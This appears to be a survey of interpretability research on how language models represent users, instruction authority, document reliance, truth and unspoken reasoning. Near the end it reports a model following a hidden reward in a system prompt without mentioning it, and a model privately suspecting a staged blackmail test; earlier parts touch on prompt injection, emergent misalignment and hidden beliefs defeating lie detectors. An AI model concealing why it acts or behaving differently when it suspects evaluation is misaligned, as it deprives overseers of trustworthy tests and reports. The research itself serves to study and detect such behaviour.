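An informal experiment posted on an online forum in 2026 tried to separate a model's judgement of the user from its refusal to help. Its author had a language model write 1,200 conversations in which an assistant helped trustworthy users and refused manipulative ones. A probe could tell these users apart by detecting refusal, so the author added another 1,200 conversations in which the assistant refused both kinds of user. The probes were trained on the activations of two small Llama models just before the answer. The author describes their performance as solid, especially in the later layers, and they did similarly well on separately written descriptions of users.

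The author then removed the part of the trust direction that overlapped with the refusal direction, and steering with the rest still changed how often the model refused. This suggests that the direction contains something other than refusal, but it may not be trust in the user. In another test, the author gave the model a short self-description and asked whether its writer was trustworthy. With the direction added, the model answered yes even for neutral descriptions, such as those of left-handed or tall people. With the direction subtracted, it became evasive instead of calling people untrustworthy, which is not what we would expect if the direction ran from distrust to trust. The author suggests that the direction could make the model judge any request favourably.

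The training conversations also covered only requests for restricted information and for technology with both harmful and harmless uses, where a professional reason is plausible. The author chose the layers and steering strengths by hand. Because this is one informal study of two small models, the existence of a distinct trust direction remains a hypothesis.

Probes trained on invented users can also fail on natural conversations. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained probes on prompts that openly stated something about the user, such as gender or education. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes had an F1 score of 0.99 on prompts like those used in training but 0.43 on natural conversations. The F1 score combines false alarms and misses, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The drop was about as large in Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. A probe can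 apparently learn to recognise a statement about the user without learning how the model represents what it has inferred about the user.

Their alternative starts from the model's own answers.

1. After a conversation, the model answers multiple-choice questions about the user, and the researchers record the probability of each option.
2. A matrix A compresses the activation *h* at the conversation's last token, which has thousands of coordinates, into a vector of 128 numbers, *v* = A*h*.
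3. A second copy of the model sees only the question. Another matrix, B, writes the vector into its activation, which becomes *h* + B*v*.
4. The researchers adjust A and B until the copy gives nearly the same probabilities as the original.

The copy does not receive the conversation, so any information in its output about this particular user must come from the 128 numbers. The training data contained about 58,000 conversations and adversarial prompts. On natural conversations, probes on these vectors reached F1 scores of 0.66 to 0.68.

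Holmov and colleagues then edited the vector, for example to change the inferred user from male to female. In Llama, this changed 78% of the answers about the edited attribute, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for a random vector of the same size. They also report that changing the inferred intent changed whether the model refused the same request. This is the best evidence so far that a judgement about the user mediates refusal. However, the edits also changed an average of 37% of the answers about the other 12 attributes, so an edit meant for intent may alter much of what the model has inferred about the user.

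### The authority of an instruction

Developers usually intend the system prompt to override the user. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) examines what happens inside Llama-3.1-8B when the two conflict, for example when the system prompt asks for at least ten sentences and the user wants fewer than five. In some of the study's 120,000 prompts, one instruction came from the system prompt and the other from the user. In the rest, both were in the user's message, with social cues that attributed them to a chief executive and an intern, the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, or a majority and a minority.

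Zeng trained probes on the last token before the answer to predict whether a model given two conflicting instructions would obey the one with higher standing, the other one, or neither. The probes' AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen correct label above a randomly chosen incorrect one, was above 0.89 for every kind of conflict, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It levelled off near layer 10 of 32, and Zeng takes this as a sign that the model represents its decision early.

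The AUC of 0.89 is weaker evidence than it seems because Zeng pooled the three outcomes into one score, which a probe can raise just by assigning a higher probability to the most common outcome. Suppose a model obeyed the user 80% of the time and the other two outcomes accounted for 10% each. A probe that ignored the prompt and always gave those same probabilities would have a pooled AUC of 0.85. The outcomes in the study were imbalanced, so pooling may account for some of the probes' success.

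Zeng also compared the directions of the probes for obedience to the higher-standing instruction. The direction for system–user conflicts had cosine similarities between −0.02 and 0.03 with the directions for the three social conflicts. The social directions had similarities of 0.10 to 0.13 with one another. Zeng concludes from this that the model encodes the system's authority differently from social authority. The difference is real but small, since even the social directions are nearly perpendicular to one another. The prompts also differ in layout, because only the system–user conflicts put the instructions in separate messages.

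Another analysis estimated how much each instruction's tokens contributed, through attention, to the score of the answer's first word. In 25.6% of the system–user prompts, one instruction raised that score and the other lowered it, and the system's instruction was the one that raised it in only 10.9% of these cases. Such opposition was less common when a majority contradicted a minority (16.4%), but the majority's instruction raised the score in 71.7% of those cases. Social cues thus seem to settle conflicts more reliably than the system role does, at least in this model.

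Zeng then tried to use steering to give the system prompt the influence that social consensus has. The steering direction was the average activation on majority–minority conflicts minus the average on system–user conflicts. In a test with one question about the capital of China, steering did not give the system prompt more authority. Stronger steering shortened the answer whether the system prompt or the user asked for brevity, and a random vector sometimes had a similar effect.

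*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, addressed several of these weaknesses. It tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions that a program can check, such as answering in JSON (a data format) or in plain prose. When only one instruction was present, every model followed it at least 94% of the time. When the system prompt and the user disagreed, Llama-3.1-8B obeyed the system prompt 10% of the time, the lowest rate, and the highest-scoring model obeyed it 96% of the time.

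They balanced the two outcomes before training probes on Llama, so that guessing would be right half the time. The best probe predicted the winner with 97% accuracy. A classifier given only the pair of instructions, their phrasing and which one was in the system prompt reached 80%, so most of the probe's success could have come from these features of the prompt. Only the remaining 17 percentage points are evidence that the activations contain more information about the outcome.

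A probe that predicts which of two conflicting instructions a model will follow does not necessarily measure authority. Balp-Straffon and colleagues also put both instructions in the user's message and checked how often the model followed the first one. Any change in that rate when the first instruction moves to the system prompt shows how much weight the model gives to the system role.

| Effect of moving the instruction to the system prompt | Models (change in percentage points) |
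|---|---|
| The model follows it more often | Gemma-4-31B (+45), gpt-oss-20b (+20), Gemma-4-E4B (+19) |
| Little change | Gemma-3-27B (+2), Gemma-4-E2B (−3) |
| The model follows it less often | Two Llama models (−29 and −26), Qwen2.5-7B (−15) |

The probes worked about equally well in gpt-oss-20b (93%), which gives the system prompt extra weight, and in Qwen2.5-7B (95%), which gives it less. Activations can therefore be used to predict which instruction a model will follow even if the model gives the system prompt no special authority.

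The study also casts doubt on comparisons between probe directions. Three standard methods for finding a direction that separates the same two outcomes gave very different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.02, 0.07 and 0.30 between them, averaged over layers. If directions for the same decision can be nearly perpendicular, the low similarities in Zeng's study are not enough to show that a model encodes two kinds of authority separately. Zeng used one method throughout, which makes the comparison fairer, but a better test would be whether a probe trained on social conflicts predicts the outcome of system–user conflicts.

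Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered Llama on four of the conflicts. Steering along the average of four probe directions raised the share of intelligible answers that obeyed the system prompt from 13% to 53%, while steering along the direction that best separated the outcomes raised it only to 16%. The averaged direction had almost no effect in two of the eight arrangements, including one of the two that set JSON against plain text. All the instructions concerned form, wording or style, so the results may not apply to conflicts about safety.

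Authority might depend less on which instruction the model follows than on who it takes to be speaking. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) trains probes on identical web text placed inside the tags for different roles, and reports that a model can represent text as coming from the wrong role. Such a probe comes closer to measuring authority than one that predicts which instruction the model will follow, because researchers can apply it to any passage, even when no instructions conflict.

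However, a model isn't always more cautious where its activations separate adversarial from benign content more clearly. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026) sent models the same content either in the user's message or through a tool, such as a search engine. The researchers expected probes to distinguish adversarial from benign content more accurately in the channel where a model refused more. That prediction failed both in Llama 3.3 70B, which complied less with content from tools, and in GPT-OSS 120B, which showed the opposite pattern on the paper's measure of trust. The researchers then used activation patching to investigate why.

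### A document or the model's memory

Even a model that obeys every instruction may have to choose between sources of information. If a document says the capital of France is London, the model may answer "London" from the document or "Paris" from its training. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict.

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for a single direction that controls whether a model uses the context or ignores it. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to follow an added instruction to either ignore the context or use only the context. They then paired prompts that had the same document and question but opposite instructions, and so different correct answers. They scored the model by pair accuracy, which counts a pair only if both answers are right.

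They then patched activations between the two prompts in a pair. Replacing the attention outputs at layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer from "London" to "Paris" or vice versa. The document's answer became prominent only after layer 24. The researchers infer that the middle layers encode which source to use and that later layers fetch the answer from it.

At layer 16, they searched for a direction *u* of length 1 such that swapping only the projection onto *u* between the two prompts would switch the answer. To control the model, they removed the instruction and set the projection to a fixed value *c*, replacing the activation *h* with

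*h* − (*h* · *u*)*u* + *cu*

Setting *c* to 6 should make the model follow the document, and setting it to −6 should make it answer from memory. Pair accuracy with these settings was 83%, compared with 95% when the trained model received written instructions. In the ordinary chat model, without the special training or any examples in the prompt, the same direction gave 73%, much higher than written instructions did. The researchers found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

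This is good evidence that the direction can control the choice of source. Minder and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.908 between how well a version of the model performed the task and how far apart the two instructions moved its projections onto the direction. This compares versions of a model, not individual answers. The method worked best when the model could copy its answer directly from the document. They leave open whether the direction also influences instruction following in general. If it does, that would connect reliance on documents to authority.

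The direction came from explicit instructions about which source to use, and ordinary prompts seldom contain them. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, instead gave models questions with passages that contradicted their memory, and sorted the prompts by whether each model answered from the passage or from memory. They then picked the SAE features whose strengths were most informative about which source the model used. Some features were stronger before answers from the passage, and others before answers from memory.

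To steer a model towards memory, they lower the document features and raise the memory features. For each feature with current strength *z*, and average strengths *z*_C before document answers and *z*_M before memory answers, the amounts are

removed from document features: min(*z*, *z*_C)
added to memory features: max(*z*_M − *z*, 0)

The edit depends on how active each feature already is. If a document feature has a strength of 2 and its average is 5, the method removes only 2. If a memory feature has a strength of 1 and its average is 4, the method adds 3. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on one of the two datasets.

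| Model | Memory answers, before → after steering to memory | Document answers, before → after steering to the document |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 26.6 → 47.5 | 42.7 → 77.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 22.2 → 43.8 | 41.7 → 69.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26.3 → 44.1 | 46.0 → 73.8 |

Steering towards the document worked better than steering towards memory. Even when the model was steered towards memory, fewer than half of its answers matched what it had memorised. In Llama 3, prompt examples that demonstrated the desired choice did almost as well as steering, at 43.7% for memory and 73.4% for the document.

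Steering failed when it changed only one set of features. Removing those for the unwanted source left no correct answers of either kind, and adding those for the wanted source gave worse results than no steering. An edit that ignored the features' current strengths had almost no effect. Zhao and colleagues also trained probes to detect whether a passage contradicted the model's memory, and these were most accurate in the middle layers. The probes may partly detect implausible text, because a passage that contradicts a well-known fact may also read oddly.

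*Sparse Latents Steer Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily a measure of reliance on a document can be mistaken for a measure of good judgement. The paper studied Llama-3.1-8B with documents supplied by a search system. It scored each SAE feature by how much more often the feature was active when the model answered from the document than when it answered from memory. A feature active in 90% of answers from the document and 20% of answers from memory would score 0.7. Amplifying one high-scoring feature could switch the model from memory to the document almost every time.

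However, the test counted a switch as successful if the answer shared enough words with the document, whether or not it was right. In one example, the question is which company used Saint Helena as a port, and the document mentions only a ship that called there. The model switches from the correct "East India Company" to "Royal Mail Ship". The feature makes the model copy from the document even when the document doesn't answer the question.

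When Xin and colleagues changed the wording of the prompt, only the features in early layers still steered the model as expected. They suggest that early layers encode the general choice, while later ones are tied to particular tasks or words. Minder and colleagues found that layer 16 was important, which seems to conflict with this, but the studies used different methods and prompts, and a feature that can start the process may be in a different layer from the decision.

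Later work questions whether one dimension is enough, because a single scale from memory to document can't describe a model that draws heavily on both when they agree, or on neither when it guesses. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) gives each source its own dimension and follows both as the model writes. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) uses a single direction again, computed by comparing prompts with and without a conflict, and reports that it works across different kinds of knowledge conflict.

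A useful reading of the model's activations should also predict its answers better than simpler methods do. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), when a document contradicts something the model knows, the main factor in which one it follows is how strongly the training data established the fact. A Llama model followed the document 84.6% of the time when its prior certainty about the fact was low, and 53.8% of the time when that certainty was high. We could therefore predict many of the model's choices from how well known a fact is, without looking at its activations.

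### Credible and unreliable sources

Relying on a document is also different from judging it credible, as the Saint Helena example shows. A test of credibility must use equally plausible claims, so that only the source differs. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) compares newspapers, governments and social media this way, but it studies the models' answers, not their activations.

There is less evidence on whether models represent credibility internally. *Do You Trust Me?* (2026) trained probes on every attention head of three models to recognise how trustworthy a text seems. The best probe in each model was right only 62% to 67% of the time, and choosing the best of so many probes probably inflates these figures. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) claims a stronger result for models that process images as well as text. It reports that they encode how credible particular news outlets are, and that this encoding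 affects their answers. The study covers only eight outlets, mostly English-language, and compares the models with a disputed third-party rating.

### Documents that give no instructions

People give chatbots many documents that neither contain instructions nor answer a factual question, such as an essay, a company's account of its history or a collection of political articles. These documents might still change how the model responds to unrelated requests.

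There is evidence that reading documents can change the views a model expresses. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that Grok 4's expressed political views shifted by 27.2% after it read texts from the opposing side, and that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety questions. The Grok result is more relevant here because a discussion can apply pressure in ways that a document can't. Both are commercial models whose internals aren't public, so the evidence is only behavioural.

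*Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) studies open-weight models using a design that would suit longer texts. The researchers wrote a 26-clause constitution covering ten values and placed it in the system prompt, then reversed the clause that ranks one value above another while keeping the user's request the same. Almost all of the text stays the same, so a change in an internal reading can't be due to the document's length or general subject. But a constitution is an instruction about how to set priorities, so this design doesn't test the effect of a text that only describes someone's values.

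No controlled study appears to have measured activations while a model reads a long document of that kind and then answers unrelated questions. Experiments on knowledge conflicts use short passages that usually contain a possible answer. The text that lowered refusal in earlier experiments was irrelevant to the request, but it consisted of instructions rather than documents. A study of long documents would need matched control documents and activation measurements taken before the answer.

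Researchers would also need to decide what they expect to change. Suppose a user pastes in a charity's long statement of values, which puts honesty before politeness, and then asks for comments on a poem. The model might treat the statement as evidence that the user may work for the charity and prefer blunt criticism, as an instruction to be blunt, or as information about the charity that has no bearing on the poem. A blunt reply would fit either of the first two explanations. To tell them apart, researchers could take separate readings for user, role and document, then reset each one to see whether the reply becomes more polite.

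## Does an internal reading that predicts the answer also explain it?

*Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026) tests whether models' answers depend on the readings of truth probes, which are linear probes trained to separate true statements from false ones. Researchers hope to use these probes to detect lies, since a model might assert something it represents as false.

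Ghosh told models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to adopt the persona of a European scholar living in 1500, and tested them on falsehoods people believed at the time. With the persona, the models called far more of these falsehoods true, and the truth probes' readings also moved towards "true". Ghosh then removed the truth directions from the activations, and separately tested a probe at the position where the model generates its answer.

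| Measurement | Range across models |
|---|---|
| Falsehoods called true without the persona | 3–6% |
| Falsehoods called true with the persona | 41–89% |
| Reduction in the persona's effect when the truth directions are removed | 0–13% |
| Correlation between the answer-position probe and the answer | 0.82–0.94 |
| Share of the persona's effect that the answer-position probe accounts for | 1–18% |

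The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences, and also with LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. Ghosh concludes that the persona changes the answer mainly through some other feature at the answer position.

### What "accounts for" means

Suppose a model affirms 5 of 100 falsehoods without the persona and 65 with it. The persona's effect is 60 percentage points. If removing a direction shrinks the effect to 54 points, the direction accounts for 6 of the 60, or 10%. In general,

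share accounted for = 1 − (effect with the direction removed) / (effect with it in place)

Removing a direction may itself change how often the model says "true", so the comparison is cleanest if the researcher removes it from the runs both with and without the persona. The persona's effect can be measured as a difference in the number of falsehoods the model affirms, as here, or in its score for "true" relative to "false". The two measures can give different shares, because if a falsehood starts with a very high score for "true", the model may still affirm it after that score has dropped a lot.

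The squared correlation gives the share of the variation in the answers that a straight-line prediction from the reading would capture, which is 67% to 88% for Ghosh's answer-position probe. The reading therefore predicts the answer well, but the answer would hardly change if the reading no longer responded to the persona.

Unlike Usama and Chang's correlation across 17 models, this one concerns individual answers, but how much it reveals about them depends on which runs are included. If a model affirmed 3% of the falsehoods without the persona and 89% with it, a reading that was 1 whenever the persona was present and 0 otherwise would have a correlation of 0.86 with the answers over equal numbers of both runs. Yet that reading could not show which falsehoods the model would affirm. A correlation computed only from runs with the persona would be a stricter test.

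### Following the answer without producing it

A simplified example shows how a reading can predict every answer and still have little influence on them. Suppose the persona changes two coordinates of an activation, x and y, and a probe measures only x. The model's score for "true" is 0.2x + 1.8y, and the model answers "true" when the score is above zero.

| Run | x (the reading) | y | Score | Answer |
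|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | −2 | −2 | −4.0 | False |
| Persona | 2 | 2 | 4.0 | True |
| Persona, x reset | −2 | 2 | 3.2 | True |
| Persona, y reset | 2 | −2 | −3.2 | False |

The persona raises the score by 8. Resetting x removes 10% of that increase (0.8), while resetting y removes 90%. Yet x predicts the answer perfectly in the two ordinary runs, because the persona moves both coordinates together. If we measured the effect by whether the answer changes instead of by the score, x would account for none of it.

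A reading taken at the answer position might also be a consequence of the answer. Once the model has arrived at "true", the activation there may encode that answer, and a probe can detect it even if something else produced it. This could explain why a probe that accounts for so little of the answer correlates with it so strongly.

The model may also use different mechanisms for recalling a fact and for judging a statement about it. According to The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, Anthropic found that its model Claude uses one mechanism to recall that bananas are yellow and another to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. A truth probe could be measuring the judgement while an ordinary answer comes from recall. This doesn't explain Ghosh's main result very well, because the models were judging whether claims were true, but it fits the full-sentence version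 better.

### What a failed removal can hide

One objection to Ghosh's inference from the small reductions is that the model may store the same information more than once. Suppose the score for "true" were the larger of x and y. The persona would raise it from −2 to 2, but resetting only x or only y would leave it at 2. Each coordinate would account for 0% of the effect by the removal test, although resetting both would undo it completely.

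Models do seem to have this kind of redundancy. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, switched off individual neurons, the units inside a model's feed-forward networks. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, and found that it recalled facts through several paths. They studied ordinary factual recall, so a persona's effect may be less redundant, but the finding makes it risky to conclude that a direction plays no part just because removing it didn't change the answer.

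The opposite intervention, setting x to 2 in the run without the persona, could help here. If x and y are redundant, it raises the score to 2, reproducing the persona's whole effect. In the earlier example, where the score is 0.2x + 1.8y, it raises the score only from −4 to −3.2. Researchers could also remove a direction, train a new probe on the resulting activations, remove the direction that probe finds, and repeat until no probe does better than guessing. If the persona's effect remained after these removals, redundant linear copies would no longer be a plausible explanation.

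A linear probe may also find a direction that only partly overlaps with the one the model uses. Let *u* be the direction that the answer depends on and *p* the probe's direction, both of length 1, with an angle θ between them. If the persona moves the activation by *d* along *u*, removing *p* leaves a movement of

*d*(*u* − cos θ · *p*)

The part of this that still lies along *u* is *d*(1 − cos² θ), so the removal takes away a share of cos² θ. We would expect a 13% reduction if the cosine similarity were 0.36, an angle of about 69 degrees. The projection onto *p* would still rise and fall with the movement along *u*, so the probe could predict the answer well if little else varied along *p*. On this account, the model's answer might depend on a representation of truth that the probe measures only indirectly. Probe directions are known to depend on the method used to find them. In the work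 on conflicting instructions, three standard methods gave nearly unrelated directions for the same two outcomes.

If the removal affects only some layers or positions, later layers might also recover the lost information from the persona's tokens. Removing the direction at every layer and position addresses this but could damage the model's other abilities.

It would be useful to test whether the same removal disrupts judgements that should depend on the truth directions, such as true-or-false answers given without a persona. Li and colleagues, cited in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, made models more truthful by steering along a truth direction, so these directions can influence answers. If removing Ghosh's directions made a model less accurate on plain facts but left the persona's effect intact, the case against mediation would be much stronger. If it changed neither,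 the removal may have been ineffective.

Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect in at least four model families but less certain about the mechanism, and notes that the results cover only linear probes. That assessment is sensible for an informal post, and Ghosh has published the code so others can repeat the work. The experiment makes it unlikely that the directions found by these probes carry most of the persona's effect on their own. It does not show whether the model represents the scholar's beliefs as true in some other way, or identify the feature at the answer position.

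### Predicting errors and correcting them

Ghosh chose a direction because of its meaning and found that it predicted answers. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) instead searched for SAE features that predict mistakes, then tested whether changing those features changes the answer. They tested Gemma 3 models with one and four billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions about subjects such as science, medicine and common misconceptions.

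They measured the model's preference as a margin, which is the score of the correct answer's letter minus that of the highest-scoring wrong letter. If the correct letter scores 5 and the best wrong one scores 6, the margin is −1, and an intervention has to raise it by more than 1 to correct the answer. The audit had five steps.

1. The researchers presented the questions in three layouts and with the answer options in different orders. They recorded the features active on the question, on the options and at several other positions, including the last token of the prompt.
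2. They trained classifiers to predict from these features whether the model would be wrong, how large its margin would be and how uncertain it was.
3. They discarded features that seemed to track the layout, the order of the options, the correct answer's letter or the topic and wording of the text.
4. From the remaining features, they kept mainly those whose directions pointed towards the correct letter or towards the strongest wrong one. This left 55 features that they could find without knowing which option was correct.
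5. They changed one feature at a time on up to ten test questions where it was most active. They set it to zero, set it to its average, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations.

At the last token of the prompt, classifiers using the features predicted which answers would be wrong with an average AUC of 0.715. On the question's own tokens, the average AUC was only 0.569, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

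Random features predicted errors almost as well as selected ones. Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted an existing error detector, HalluSAE, which reached an AUC of 0.775 with 100 selected features in each setting. Classifiers given 100 random active features reached 0.761. Information about errors therefore seems to be spread across many features, so finding it in one feature is weak evidence that the feature causes mistakes.

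To screen out superficial features, the researchers ranked each feature by how much it depended on letter, layout, order and text, and rejected it if it came in the top fifth on any of the four. If the four rankings were independent, 59% of features would fail in any one setting by chance, so failing isn't strong evidence of a problem. But HalluSAE's features failed in 98.9% of the cases in which the detector used them, far more than chance would produce.

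The interventions had much weaker results than the predictions. Each intervention in the table changes one feature once on one prompt, and the sizes of the changes in margin are absolute values.

| Features and where they were changed | Interventions | Average change in margin | Answers corrected | Correct answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected, question and options | 41,280 | 0.187 | 35 | 36 |
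| Random, question and options | 28,545 | 0.146 | 8 | 13 |
| Selected, last prompt token | 2,500 | 0.154 | 2 | 9 |
| Random, last prompt token | 9,950 | 0.237 | 18 | 22 |
| HalluSAE, last prompt token | 3,650 | 1.760 | 5 | 9 |

On the question and options, changing the selected features corrected 0.189% of the initially wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for random features. Nourbakhsh and colleagues resampled the features to estimate the uncertainty and found that the difference was unlikely to be due to chance, but it depends on very few cases. These rates count each pairing of a feature with a prompt five times, once for each way of changing the feature. The selected features' 35 corrections came from only 14 of 8,256 pairings, and the random features' 8 corrections came from 8 of 5,709. Counting each pairing once gives rates of 0.17% and 0.14%, so most of the apparent advantage comes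 from a few prompts on which several ways of changing the same feature worked.

The selected features' larger effect on the margin is also uncertain. When the researchers adjusted for the size of the edits and other differences, the gap between selected and random features fell from 0.041 to 0.021, and its 95% interval included zero. The gap remained clear only for edits to features on the options. Features at the last prompt token predicted errors better than features on the question or the options, but changing the selected features there moved the margin less than changing random ones.

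Changing HalluSAE's features moved the margin more than ten times as far as changing the selected features at the same token, but on average it moved the margin away from the correct answer. It also didn't correct answers at a detectably higher rate. A typical HalluSAE feature was active on 58% of prompts, compared with about 0.13% for the other two groups, so HalluSAE's features may have a broad effect on the choice of letter that has little to do with whether the answer is right.

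The effects also depended on the order of the answer options. Changing a feature could favour the correct answer in one order and a wrong answer in another, and the selected features were not clearly more consistent across orders than random ones. A feature that represented a particular misconception should have much the same effect wherever the correct option appears.

SAE features may still contribute to errors despite these results, because the audit changed only one feature at a time. If a mistake depends on many features together, changing any one of them may do little. Tiwari and colleagues flipped far more answers by removing features in groups, although that didn't make the model more honest. The audit covered ordinary mistakes and did not compare system prompts, so it tests whether predictive features influence answers but doesn't show how a prompt produces its effect.

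### Prediction in new contexts

A reading can be useful for monitoring without explaining the answer. Even a side effect of the persona can give a useful warning if it still changes with the answer in situations the researchers haven't tested. The danger is that nothing in the computation may link the two. In the example with x and y, a different prompt might raise y without changing x, so the model would answer "true" while the reading stayed at −2. Training a model to keep the reading low could have the same result, because x can fall without much effect on the answer.

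*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* provides some evidence on how well truth readings carry over. The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B with 15 personas, ten of them historical figures and five general types from past eras. The researchers trained probes on 800 true and 800 false statements and read them at the last token of each new statement. They report that persona prompts change what the model says but have little effect on how it represents truth. This seems to contradict Ghosh's finding that the probes follow the persona.

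The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. The researchers compared falsehoods a persona would have believed with falsehoods on similar topics that the persona would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. For all 15 personas, the persona prompt lowered the readings for believed falsehoods less than those for rejected ones, so the probes did respond to what the persona would believe. A reading can shift in the persona's favour like this, or move partway towards "true", without reaching the range of true statements. The two experiments also used different models and tasks, and Ghosh took some readings where the model was about to answer. Testing the same claims with both procedures would show how much of the disagreement remains.

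The readings also had some predictive value for individual statements. The researchers had the model assert a falsehood in character, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." According to the summary of *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, a statement's reading predicted whether the persona models would defend it. The change in the reading caused by training also predicted this, so the relationship wasn't only due to some falsehoods sounding more plausible than others.

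The relationship was less consistent between training methods. The table gives results for Llama, with readings rescaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that develops after training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as risky financial advice.

| Training | Rise in the truth reading | Falsehoods defended | Falsehoods used in later reasoning |
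|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training, based on a written description of the character | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training raised the reading less than half as much as emergent misalignment did, but the model defended its falsehoods slightly more often. The comparison is rough because the falsehoods differed between methods. For emergent misalignment, the rise in the reading was measured on claims about historical atrocities and the people responsible for them, while the two percentages cover a wider set of topics. Still, someone who used one kind of training to learn how a rise of 0.1 relates to behaviour could easily misjudge how a model would behave after another kind.

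Even a change of format can make probe readings unreliable. The researchers trained the probes on plain text and applied them to text in a chat format. In Llama's deeper layers, the probes still ranked true statements above false ones, but the typical readings shifted, so a cut-off chosen on plain text would have been wrong. In the shallow layers, the ranking fell to chance. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) also found that activation-based lie detectors became much less accurate on models trained to hold hidden beliefs.

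Truth probes also have a logical limit, because no probe can be right about every sentence in a language that can describe that probe. *Truth is not a direction* (Jansma, 2026) shows this with the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the sentence is true, the probe must label it false, and if it is false, the probe must label it true, so the probe is wrong either way. This rules out a perfect truth detector, but a monitor for ordinary claims could still work despite failing on a few paradoxes. In Jansma's small demonstration, a probe trained on 120 sentences classified 94% of 36 new ones correctly, and its only mistakes were on ordinary arithmetic statements, such as "five times seven is thirty-five".

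### Explanation and control

A reading can predict an answer, even in new contexts, without explaining it. Someone might conclude from Ghosh's probe readings that the model affirmed a falsehood because it had come to represent the falsehood as true. That explanation holds only if the persona changed the answer by changing the representation the probe measures, and it is stronger the more of the persona's effect this change accounts for. If the change accounts for 10% of the effect, it may be part of the mechanism, but most of the effect remains unexplained.

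To correct an answer, researchers also need to know which way an intervention will move it, and whether that holds when the question is reworded. Changing HalluSAE's features strongly influenced the model's preferences but did not reliably fix its mistakes.

A successful correction also doesn't show that the researchers have found the mechanism. In the example with the score 0.2x + 1.8y, resetting y to its normal value undoes the persona's effect. Lowering x can also make the model answer "false" again, but only below −18, which is nine times as far from zero as its normal value. Reporting both how far x had to move and how far the persona moves it would help show that the persona doesn't act mainly through x.

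## What do models represent without saying it, and can they report it?

Sometimes a system prompt changes a model's answer, but the answer doesn't show why. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, and it always gave one. When they added a system prompt with a line of code that assigned a reward to even numbers, the model almost always replied with an even number and never mentioned the reward.

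Probes and persona directions help with such a case only if someone has already guessed which property to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a language model to describe activations in words. That model's descriptions of the even-number runs mentioned that even numbers earned a reward and that the request might be a test.

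### Turning an activation into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a vector. For an activation *h* and a description *z*, training tries to minimise the average of

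‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

where AR(*z*) is the reconstructor's vector. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, in which descriptions that lead to smaller errors earn higher rewards.

The quality score is 1 minus the ratio of this error to the activations' variance, which is their average squared distance from their mean. If the variance is 1 and the error is 0.25, the description captures 75% of the variance. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 60% to 80%.

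The two models could do this with a private code that no person can read. To start them off in English, the researchers first trained both on summaries written by another Claude model, which brought the figure to 30% or 40%. After the main training, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. This made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on what the descriptions mean.

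Researchers can also use the reconstructor to test a description by intervention. In the even-number experiment, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, reconstructed an activation from each version and subtracted one from the other. They added this difference at a single token of the system prompt. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. This is evidence of mediation, and the edit did not mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by promoting the words in the answer. But the behaviour depended on the size of the reward and on the sampling settings, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

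NLAs have also given researchers leads they could check by other means. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker long before the reply began, and in one case before the message contained any plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the data.

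### Unspoken signs of a test

Developers test models in staged scenarios to see whether they behave dangerously. The results are less informative if the model recognises the staging and behaves better because of it. In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In a run where Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him, its written reasoning did not mention a test, but a description of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

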